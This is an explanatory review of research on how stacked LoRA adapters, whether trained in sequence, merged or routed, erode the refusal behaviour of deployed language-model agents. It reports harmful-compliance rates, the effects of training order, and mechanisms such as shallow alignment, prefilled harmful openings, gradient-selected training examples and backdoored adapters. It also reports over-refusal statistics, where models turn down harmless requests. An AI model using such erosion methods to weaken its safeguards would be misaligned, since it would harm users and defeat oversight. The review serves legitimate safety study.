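# Does safety behaviour survive when deployed agents keep learning through stacked adapters?

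## What are stacked adapters, and how does a deployed agent learn through them?

An adapter is a small set of added weights that gives a trained language model a new skill while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Stacked adapters are several adapters acting on one model. Engineers like them because retraining a whole model for every new skill takes far more memory and storage. They matter for safety because developers train a model before release to refuse harmful requests, and every adapter added later changes the calculations those refusals depend on.

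Suppose a telephone company releases a customer-service agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as an account database and a payment system. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, such as helping someone take over another customer's account. The company adds an adapter for billing disputes in spring, one for writing short database scripts in summer, and one for Portuguese in autumn. None of the three training sets contains harmful material or refusals. In December, does the agent still refuse to help an account thief whose request is in Portuguese and looks like a billing question? Does it still help an honest customer who has lost a password?

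Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on three harmless tasks in a row. They found that across six orderings of the tasks, both models complied with more harmful requests after the training than before.

### How an adapter changes a model

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new examples, adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become so common that "a LoRA" now usually means an adapter. Training leaves the original matrix W frozen and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

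W′ = W + BA

For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + BAx. Matrix A squeezes the input down to r numbers, where r is the rank of the adapter, and B expands those r numbers back to full length. At the start A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The correction grows as training proceeds. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which one can treat as part of B.)

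A matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 values each, so training adjusts 131,072 values, or 0.78% of the original number. Using lower ranks or adapting fewer matrices reduces the number further. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes, so a company can keep every adapter it has trained.

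The low rank also limits which directions the adapters can change. Ten rank-16 corrections add up to a correction of rank at most 160. In that one matrix, the ten adapters together can therefore change the output only within a subspace of at most 160 of the 4,096 dimensions, and at least 3,936 independent input directions still produce exactly the same output as before.

This bound offers limited reassurance because it restricts the number of directions but not the size of the change along each one. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measured the total size of the weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) in each of four public adapters for the same 8-billion-parameter model. The values ranged from 1.1 for a general language adapter to 16.6 for a mathematics adapter. A change in an early layer also alters the input to every later layer. And if refusal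 depends on only a few directions, 160 are more than enough to disturb it.

Because the correction is simply added to the weights, an engineer can compute W + BA once, store the result and run the model at its original speed. Subtracting BA recovers W. The engineer can also keep the adapter separate and apply it as requests come in, which is somewhat slower but lets one server switch between skills. Hu and colleagues noted that once an adapter is merged into the weights, a server can no longer easily process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

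### Three ways to stack

**Sequential training.** The telephone company could train the billing adapter on the released model, fold it in, train the scripting adapter on the result, fold that in too, and carry on. After adapter number k the matrix is

Wₖ = Wₖ₋₁ + BₖAₖ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built their stacks this way from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer and 5,000 examples each of code generation, German-language summarization and science questions. The second adapter is trained with the first one active and before the third exists, so it can build on the first or compensate for it. Removing the newest adapter therefore restores the previous model exactly, but removing the billing adapter from beneath the other two leaves a combination that nobody has trained.

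**Merging.** Here the company trains each adapter separately on the original model, or downloads adapters that strangers have trained, and adds them up:

W′ = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + … + λₖBₖAₖ

The numbers λ set how strongly each adapter counts. If every λ equals 1, this is the same expression as the sequential sum, and the difference lies entirely in how the Bs and As came about. In merging, no adapter has trained in the presence of any other, so nothing has prepared them to work together. (The sum has to run over the products BA. Adding up the Bs and the As first and multiplying afterwards would create cross terms such as B₁A₂ that belong to no task.)

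The idea of combining weight changes by arithmetic comes from work on whole models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, and showed that adding and subtracting these vectors steers a model's behaviour. For an adapter, the task vector is the collection of its BA products. In image models, adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that separate specialist models reached on the same tasks, and adding all eight kept 91.2% at best. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. So a weight change can carry a disposition as well as a skill, and adding one can introduce a disposition nobody wanted.

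Merging depends on a shared starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same weights tend to stay in one connected region of good solutions, where their averages also work well. Networks trained independently arrange their internal units in unrelated orders, so adding their weights mixes unrelated parts. Even a small mismatch in the starting model does damage. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public adapters to see whether each declared exactly the intended base model and was large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed both checks. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3.1, the loss on a mathematics test rose from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points, and nearly all of the rise came from swapping in an adapter made for Llama-3. Aharon and colleagues also note that an adapter can pass both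 checks and still be unsafe, since it may contain a hidden backdoor.

**Routing.** The company can also leave all adapters separate and let a selection rule, the router, choose among them for each request:

output = Wx + w₁(x)B₁A₁x + w₂(x)B₂A₂x + … + wₖ(x)BₖAₖx

The weights w now depend on the request x, and most of them are zero. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) trains 260 adapters on separate tasks for each of three base models and combines them with a router that needs no training. The router runs the request once with all 260 adapters attached, measures the size of each adapter's output in the model's last block, and mixes the 20 adapters with the largest outputs in proportion to those sizes. The router is meant for pools that change constantly as engineers add and retire adapters.

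As with merging, each adapter is trained separately, but here there is no single finished model for a safety team to test. Choosing 20 adapters out of 260 gives about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets, before counting the different weights within a set. The router scores adapters by how strongly they respond to the request, not by how safe they are, so it chooses a mixture for a harmful request in the same way as for any other.

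### Safety behaviour, forgetting and interference

Safety behaviour consists of refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, and acting honestly and carefully when using tools. Two standard measures cover refusing and answering.

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Researchers usually call it the attack success rate, or ASR, even when the "attack" is just a plain request for something like working malware. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 such requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on topics including cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. A second language model classified each answer as harmful or safe. With 240 requests, a measured rate near 20% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a three-point difference between two methods could be due to chance.

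The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It is tested with questions that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The same paper uses 500 such questions from the OR-Bench collection and 250 from XSTest. Either measure is misleading on its own. A model that refuses everything would be useless to a telephone company, but it would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate of zero, along with an over-refusal rate of 100%.

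Neither covers honesty or careful tool use. An agent may refuse to explain account theft and still send a refund to the wrong account because it skipped an identity check.

Later skills can damage earlier behaviour through catastrophic forgetting or interference. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability because later training changed the weights behind it, as when an agent stops refusing account thieves while it trains on billing disputes. Interference occurs when one task's weight change harms behaviour that depends on another's, and it can happen without further training. For example, the billing and scripting adapters may each leave refusal intact, but adding them together breaks it.

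The terms "forgetting" and "interference" overlap in the literature. Aharon and colleagues treat every merge as one more task in a sequence, with the original model's abilities as the first, so they call the loss of those abilities forgetting. When they added four separately trained adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming problems. No training followed the merge, so interference is the more exact word. At half strength (every λ set to 0.5), accuracy recovered to 70.5% on mathematics but only to 56.1% on programming. They also tested adapters one at a time, because an adapter that harms the model by itself will make any merge look bad. Their tests covered skills but not refusal, and a model can lose either without losing the other.

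### What deployed agents do today

Much of what is called agent learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four things that a self-evolving agent may change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. Only the first involves weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights that store everything they learn in the surrounding prompts, memory and code. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the system proposes new prompts, skills or memories and keeps the ones that score higher. Across seven such methods and six models, Ren found that this selection was no better than chance at telling helpful candidates from harmful ones.

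The telephone company's agent could learn billing this way, by looking up a written procedure when needed. Bad notes can also make an agent unsafe, but they don't alter the model, and deleting them undoes the change in behaviour. Results about adapters do not apply to agents that learn from notes.

Some research systems combine the two routes. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves an agent's experience from notes in external memory into the model's weights. Before deleting the notes, the system compares the updated model without them to the original model with them.

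Adapters are in commercial use, mainly to give each customer a slightly different model. The hosting company Fireworks AI advertises hundreds of adapters on a single base model at the running cost of the base model alone. Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells access to models that run on them, offers a similar service in private preview and suggests one adapter for each customer's private codebase. *Compress then Serve*, a 2025 conference paper, describes serving more than a thousand adapters at 80% of the speed of serving one. But serving many adapters from one server doesn't necessarily mean combining them in one answer. If each request activates only its own customer's adapter, the adapters don't interact, and the safety question reduces to what a single adapter does.

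Apple tried the same idea on personal devices. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) announced that app developers could train LoRA adapters for the company's models. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, each adapter is about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of the system model, so developers had to train a new one whenever the model changed. On the same page, Apple tells developers to evaluate their adapters for safety, which leaves that job to thousands of separate app makers. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. A stack of adapters stops working when its base model is replaced, so the stacks that last longest will be those on models that their owners don't replace.

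OpenAI is restricting hosted fine-tuning, where a customer sends examples and the provider trains the model, while Microsoft has extended it for some models. OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve service on May 7, 2026. According to the company's email, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Microsoft extended training on two older OpenAI models for its current customers, and reported that hundreds of them had run trillions of tokens (word fragments) through fine-tuned versions.

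The clearest public example of a deployed agent whose weights keep changing is Composer, the coding agent of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. The tests include CursorBench, the company's coding benchmark. The updates change all the model's weights instead of adding adapters to a stack.

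There is therefore little public evidence about agents like the one in the opening example, which keeps adding adapters to a single model after release. Hosting companies describe adapters that belong to separate customers, and Cursor retrains the whole model. Most direct experiments on stacking use three to five adapters, well below the ten in the calculation above, on open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the models behind the leading commercial agents.

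## How much refusal is lost when adapters are trained one after another?

Training three harmless adapters in a row raised the harmful-compliance rate from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B, from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B, and from 2.1% to 8.5% in Gemma-2-9B. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado obtained these averages by running the three tasks in all six possible orders, as the baseline for a test of replay.

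Whether Llama or Mistral lost more refusal depends on the measure. The rate of carrying out harmful requests rose by 27.7 percentage points for Llama and 16.6 for Mistral, but Mistral originally carried out more of them. As a share of the harmful requests each model originally did not carry out, the net loss is 29% for Llama, 35% for Mistral and 7% for Gemma.

### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each adapter with three passes over its examples of Python code, German news summaries or school science questions. The models learned the tasks. For example, Mistral's code completion score, which measures similarity to the correct line on a scale of 100, rose from 9.8 to about 54. The researchers repeated the HarmBench test after training each adapter.

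The table shows the harmful-compliance rate, in percent, after one, two and three adapters. Llama started at 5.8 and Mistral at 52.1.

| Order of tasks | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 |
| Science, German, code | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 |
| German, code, science | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 |
| Code, science, German | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 |
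| German, science, code | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 |
| Science, code, German | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 |

In the worst run for Llama, the original model carried out 14 of the 240 harmful requests. It carried out 69 after an adapter trained only on German news summaries, 73 after the code adapter, and 125 after the science adapter.

The rate fell at eight steps in the table, though no run returned to its starting rate. Five of the falls could be chance, but the other three are too large for that (15.0 and 8.7 points on Mistral, 14.2 on Llama), and all three came when code was the last task. Code training doesn't protect a model, however, since a code adapter trained first took Llama from 5.8% to 30.4%. Perhaps a model just trained on code answers more requests with useless fragments, which the judging model would not count as harmful. Llama's refusals of harmless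 requests varied little between orders, which suggests that its tendency to refuse had not returned.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained three adapters on them in turn. Harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral, so stacked adapters can weaken refusal even when they all train on the same kind of task. The three adapters together used about as much code and as many training steps as the single code adapter in the table. Harmful compliance on Llama ended at 28.7% with three adapters and 30.4% with one, while on Mistral it ended at 69.6% with three and 59.2% with one. The amount of training therefore seems to matter more than the number of adapters on Llama, but the number may have its own effect on Mistral. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results don't settle this.

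The rise is reliable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order in the table with three random seeds, and the final rates had standard deviations of 2.5 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral. The rate also rose on three other sets of harmful requests, though by different amounts. Llama started between 1% and 5% on these sets and ended at 12.8% on AdvBench, 25.3% on JailbreakBench and 28.6% on the harmful part of OR-Bench. All of these are fixed requests in English, and an attacker who adapts the wording to the model would probably succeed more often. No person checked a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts.

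### Some of the lost refusal was unwanted

Before adapter training, Llama-3-8B refused far too much, turning down 72.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the hard part of OR-Bench. After three adapters, it refused 12.3%, averaged over the six orders. Mistral's refusal rate on the same requests fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, both models started at 4.8% and had little room to improve.

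A telephone company would welcome part of this drop in refusals, because a customer who asks how to get into a locked account is usually the owner and needs help. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts a general instruction-following dataset first in its chain of tasks to reduce excessive refusal.

After the training, Llama refused both harmful and harmless requests less often, but it still told the two apart. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado counted refusals of 60 harmful OR-Bench requests, using the same judge as for the harmless ones. Over three of the six orders, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 64%, while its refusals of harmless ones fell from 72% to 11%. The gap between the two rates widened from about 25 percentage points to 53.

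In Mistral, by contrast, the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests shrank from 59 points to 11. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 72% to 15%, and refusals of harmless ones fell from 13% to 4%. Sixty requests is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. "Loss of refusal" therefore covers two different outcomes, and a company that tracks only customer complaints would see an improvement in both.

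### Do the losses accelerate?

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that each adapter did more damage than the one before, a pattern that would be a serious problem for a long-lived agent. The paper proposes a method for keeping training away from the weights that carry safety. For comparison, the researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, without this protection. They used rank-16 adapters and 5,000 examples each from medicine, law, code, finance and science, in that order.

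Guo and colleagues score safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9, with successive losses of 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points. They describe the first three losses as accelerating and attribute the later slowdown to refusal approaching a floor. The rise from 16.8 to 17.9 is smaller than the usual variation between their training runs, so the evidence for acceleration is mainly the rise from 13.1 to 16.8 between medicine and law.

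The trajectory follows only one order of subjects, so law may have done more damage than medicine either because it came second or because of its subject matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoid this problem by using six orders, with every task appearing twice in every position. Averaged over the orders, Llama's harmful compliance rose by 17.4 points with the first adapter, 6.5 with the second and 3.8 with the third. Mistral's rose by 12.2 points with the first and 6.5 with the second, then fell by about 2 with the third.

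On this evidence, the loss of refusal from each adapter shrinks as more are trained. The first adapter accounted for nearly two thirds of Llama's total loss, so even one harmless update is a serious concern for a safety team. Later updates are still not safe, because when science was the third adapter trained on Llama, it alone added 13 points to the loss in one training order and 22 in the other.

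### Can the SafeAnchor score be right?

Guo and colleagues' score averages three percentages. The first is the share of HarmBench requests that the model refuses. The second is its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The third is 100 minus its bias score on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. For an average of 91.4, the three must add up to 274.2, so even a model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would need at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA.

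That is a high figure for a small model. The fine-tuned models of Bach and colleagues, which are newer than Llama-2 and have 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored about 38 to 50 on TruthfulQA. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and researchers score the benchmark in several ways. But a model that scored 50 on TruthfulQA could reach at most 83.3 on the combined score. Guo and colleagues do not give the three parts of the score for their starting model, so readers cannot check the sum directly.

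Guo and colleagues give their other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a starting score of 88.7. To reach that score, it would have to refuse at least 66.1% of harmful requests, even with perfect marks on the other two tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that version 0.2 of the model carried out 52.1% of the harmful requests they gave it, so it refused at most 47.9%. Guo and colleagues do not name the version they used, and a different version or a more lenient judge could explain part of the gap.

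The final score of 24.9 is also odd. It means that the three parts add up to 74.7. If TruthfulQA stayed near 38, the lowest value among Bach's models, then the bias score must have been at least 63, even if the model refused nothing. Under BBQ's usual scoring, random guessing would give a bias score near zero. The same table also lists the unprotected model's average score across subjects as exactly 62.7 after one, two and three domains, although after the first it had not yet been trained on law or code.

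These points make the exact size of the losses unreliable, so the six numbers are poor evidence for acceleration or for how far refusal would fall after five adapters. They don't cast doubt on the direction of the result, because other experiments also find that unprotected training weakens refusal.

### Does the order of the tasks matter?

Two of these studies disagree on whether training order matters. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Llama's final harmful-compliance rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, with the same 15,000 training examples. Guo and colleagues also tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, with five runs each, and their unprotected models finished between 40.5 and 44.9 on the safety score. They conclude that the erosion depends little on order.

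The range on Llama is about thirteen times the standard deviation between repeated runs, too wide to be explained by chance. Much of it depends on which task came last. Llama ended at 47.7% on average when science came last, 30.8% when German did and 22.1% when code did. Mistral showed the same ranking with smaller gaps, and the ranking held when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with another seed. But a science adapter trained first left Llama at only 10.4%, so the damage from training science last also depended on the adapters beneath it.

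Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because averaging three tests dilutes a change in any one of them. If only refusal differed between orders, Llama's range of 32.5 points would shrink to about 11 on the combined score. Likewise, the 4.4-point gap between Guo and colleagues' best and worst orders could reflect a 13-point difference in refusal.

The tasks differ too. Code completion, German summaries and science questions have little in common in language or in the form of the answer. Medicine and law, as Guo and colleagues taught them, both mostly involve answering questions in English, so swapping their order changes less. The effect of order also depends on the model. Across the same six orders, the final rate varied by 18 points on Mistral and by fewer than 10 on Gemma.

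An earlier experiment supports the idea that the later task determines how much of the earlier one a model retains. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of tasks, one on safety and one on general knowledge. A model that had learned to answer BBQ's questions correctly lost 43 points of accuracy on them after training on school science questions, but only 14 after training on yes-or-no common-sense questions. In the reverse order, with science first and BBQ second, it lost about one point on science. The model never lost more than about four points on another safety task, which used free conversation.

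Ung and colleagues started from a model without safety training and measured correct answers rather than refusal, so their numbers do not apply to a released agent. Their result does fit the pattern on Llama, where the same adapter had a mild effect at one position in the sequence and a severe effect at another.

Guo and colleagues find small differences between training orders. Without their protection, the two lowest scores, 40.5 and 41.3, belong to orders that end with medicine. With it switched on, the orders that end with code finish highest. These results do not match their statement that orders ending with code tend to finish slightly lower.

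The finding that order can matter is therefore the better supported of the two, at least for stacks of dissimilar tasks. Companies rarely choose the order, because they train adapters as needs arise. A company that tests safety after training billing, scripting and Portuguese adapters in one order learns little about the safety of the same adapters trained in a different order.

### Longer chains and larger models

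Bach and colleagues trained four adapters one after another, on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Each adapter had rank 32, twice the rank in the experiments above. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B carried out 2.1% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and Llama-3.1-8B carried out 3.2%. Over the four stages, the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B carried out an average of 36.7%, and the unprotected Llama-3.1-8B an average of 44.2%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%.

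An average over stages doesn't show the final refusal rate or how refusal changed along the way. On Llama-3.1 the standard deviation was 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the stages, so refusal must have varied widely as adapters were added. The same model averaged 27.8% on HarmBench. Because the models, tests and training settings all differ from those of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, we can't tell how much the fourth adapter or the higher rank contributed.

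An older study, *TRACE* (2023), found almost no erosion. It is the benchmark from which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their three tasks, and it trains models, including Llama-2-Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tasks in a row. GPT-4 compared the trained and original models' answers to 178 prompts that ask for hate speech. Most comparisons ended in a tie, and *TRACE* concludes that learning general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected.

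This is weaker evidence than the length of the chain suggests. The test covered only hate speech, which models may keep refusing for longer than other harmful requests. The adapter-trained models also performed poorly. After eight tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 12.7 on the tasks it had just learned, while the original model reached 38.9 with only six worked examples in its prompt. A model that can hardly answer a question about finance may also fail to write persuasive hate speech, and a judge could rate that failure as safe as a refusal.

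*TRACE* does not rule out that some models still refuse some requests after a long chain of adapters. The measured losses come from models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with three to five adapters, and they vary too much between models to predict the refusal rate after a tenth adapter.

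## Why does training on harmless tasks weaken refusal?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that harmless training can weaken refusal. They trained two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, economic harm, political campaigning and fraud, which would worry a telephone company most. The Llama-2 figures come from training all the weights, not an adapter.

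Other researchers have since proposed five explanations. The evidence best supports two of them together, that refusal depends heavily on the opening words of an answer and that harmless training can disrupt those opening words while the model still recognises harm. The evidence is weaker, especially for adapters, that models return to their pre-training behaviour or that safety losses accelerate.

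### Refusal may depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers, which it calls shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced the pre-trained version, which has had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful requests it complied with fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

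Harmless training could disturb these openings by accident. The safety-trained model tends to start a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a training example for database queries starts with the query itself. This mismatch causes large weight changes for the first few tokens, which may also affect how the model starts its refusals. Training on database queries raised Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 13.6% within ten steps, and to only 14.9% after more than 600.

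If large early steps weaken refusal, smaller ones should prevent this. Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, gradually over the first ten steps. After training on database queries, harmful compliance was 3.3% instead of 15.4%, and after training on dialogue summaries it was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. The model learned both tasks as well as it did without the gradual increase.

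These results are stronger evidence for the role of early training steps than for the role of first tokens. The researchers also tried a training rule that limits changes to the first five tokens. For dialogue summaries, the rule alone left harmful compliance at 23.1%. Adding the gradual start lowered it to 3.2%, barely better than the gradual start alone.

A different experiment supports the shallow-alignment explanation more directly. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to refusing even after a harmful opening, then gave it ordinary training on dialogue summaries. It carried out 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the unmodified model. Some of that benefit may come from the extra practice at refusing that the first stage included. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also finds that safety training need not be shallow. A model trained to assess a request before answering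 differs from its version without that training throughout the assessment, not just in the first tokens.

If alignment is shallow, refusal should drop sharply at the start of training for each adapter in a chain whose answers begin in an unfamiliar way. Starting each adapter's training gradually should then prevent much of the loss. The large first loss on Llama-3 loosely fits this prediction, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test refusal while an adapter was still training.

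### Models may drift back towards pre-training behaviour

Pre-training a language model uses trillions of tokens, while safety training uses far fewer. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that, because of this difference, further training undoes the safety training first. They call this tendency elasticity, comparing the model to a stretched spring.

Their theorem concerns a model fitted to a large dataset, a small dataset and a little new data. As the new data grows, the fit to the small dataset worsens faster than the fit to the large one, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training text as safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as fast.

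To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe conversations started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, safety declined faster in the larger ones.

It is unclear how far this applies to harmless adapters, because billing examples do not directly oppose safety training the way unsafe conversations do. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas an adapter trains only on the newest data, with no pre-training text to pull the model back towards it.

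Bach and colleagues looked for the drift by training two models on harmless data from Dolly, another public set of instructions. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its pre-trained and safety-trained versions, where a distance of 0 means identical predictions. The examples that weakened refusal most also moved both models closest to their pre-trained versions. Qwen2.5-7B ended nearer to its pre-trained version than to its safety-trained one. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, but it was still much nearer to its safety-trained version (0.14) than to its pre-trained version (0.51). Refusal can therefore weaken considerably while a model's predictions stay closer to those of its safety-trained version.

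Elasticity predicts that each adapter in a chain will weaken refusal less than the one before, until the model complies with harmful requests about as often as the pre-trained model does. The shrinking losses of refusal on Llama-3 fit this prediction, but they also fit any explanation in which the model has less refusal left to lose after each adapter.

### A few training examples may do most of the damage

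A training example's gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly improve the model's answer to it. According to the gradient-conflict explanation, a small share of harmless examples cause most of the weakening in refusal because their gradients work against safety training.

Bach and colleagues found that how much refusal weakens depends on the size of the training examples' gradients. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the fifth of the Dolly dataset with the largest gradients raised harmful compliance from 2.1% to 18.4%. A random fifth raised it to 12.7%, and a fifth with medium gradients to 5.8%. Large gradients tend to come from examples with very short answers, such as a category label, where the model would normally write several sentences. This resembles the mismatch that Qi, Panda and colleagues found with database queries, so the gradient conflict and shallow alignment explanations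 partly overlap.

Conflicting examples can make the loss of refusal worse, but refusal also weakens without them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. With random examples, harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 76.2%. With the examples that conflicted least with safety, it still reached 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on how the examples were ranked. In one variant of the model with extra safety training, the least-conflicting examples under one ranking method led to more harmful compliance than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

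The choice of examples may also matter less when training an adapter than when training all the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. A judging model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on these examples raised the average from 1.11 to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples. With a rank-64 adapter, the average was 1.18 for the selected examples and 1.31 for random ones. The adapter may have learned little, because it used the same learning rate as full training and adapters usually need a higher one. On Qwen3-1.7B, the selected examples led to more harmful answers than random ones even with an adapter (3.15 against 2.68).

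If conflicting examples weaken refusal over a chain of adapters, leaving them out of each adapter's training should preserve it. In Bach and colleagues' four-task chain, Qwen3-4B's average harmful-compliance rate fell from 16.6% to 11.8% when the adapters were trained on a random subset of examples, and to 6.0% when they were trained on medium-gradient examples. Training on fewer examples, whatever their gradients, therefore accounted for nearly half of the drop to 6.0%.

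### Does safety loss grow as the fourth power of training time?

Training on an unrelated task can weaken refusal. This is surprising because refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions among billions of weights, so such training should almost never disturb it. Springer and colleagues argue that it does because training follows a curved path, which can start out harmlessly and then bend into those directions.

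Let θ* be the weights of the safe model and Δθ the change from them. For small changes, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's answers to safety-related prompts. The theorem assumes smooth, continuous training and four further conditions:

- The starting model already gives the ideal safe answers. (A weaker condition on the loss near θ* is also enough.)
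- A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in F.
- The new task's first gradient, g, lies almost entirely outside those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss pushes the training path into those directions with at least a certain strength, γ.

After training time t, the weights have changed by

Δθ = −t g + ½ t² H g + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, by assumption. The second does, and it grows with t². Because the loss of safety depends on the square of the movement, it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8.

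Suppose the log-probability of safe answers falls by 0.01 over the first 100 training steps. If the fall grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, it would reach 0.16 after 200 steps (2⁴ × 0.01) and 0.81 after 300 (3⁴ × 0.01). If it grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would reach only 0.02 and 0.03. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The fall in log-probability is also a different measure from the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

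The proof doesn't establish fourth-power growth at the start of training, where the theorem is supposed to apply. Its lower bound subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, and t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A stricter assumption, that the first gradient has exactly zero effect on safe answers, would remove the cubic term.

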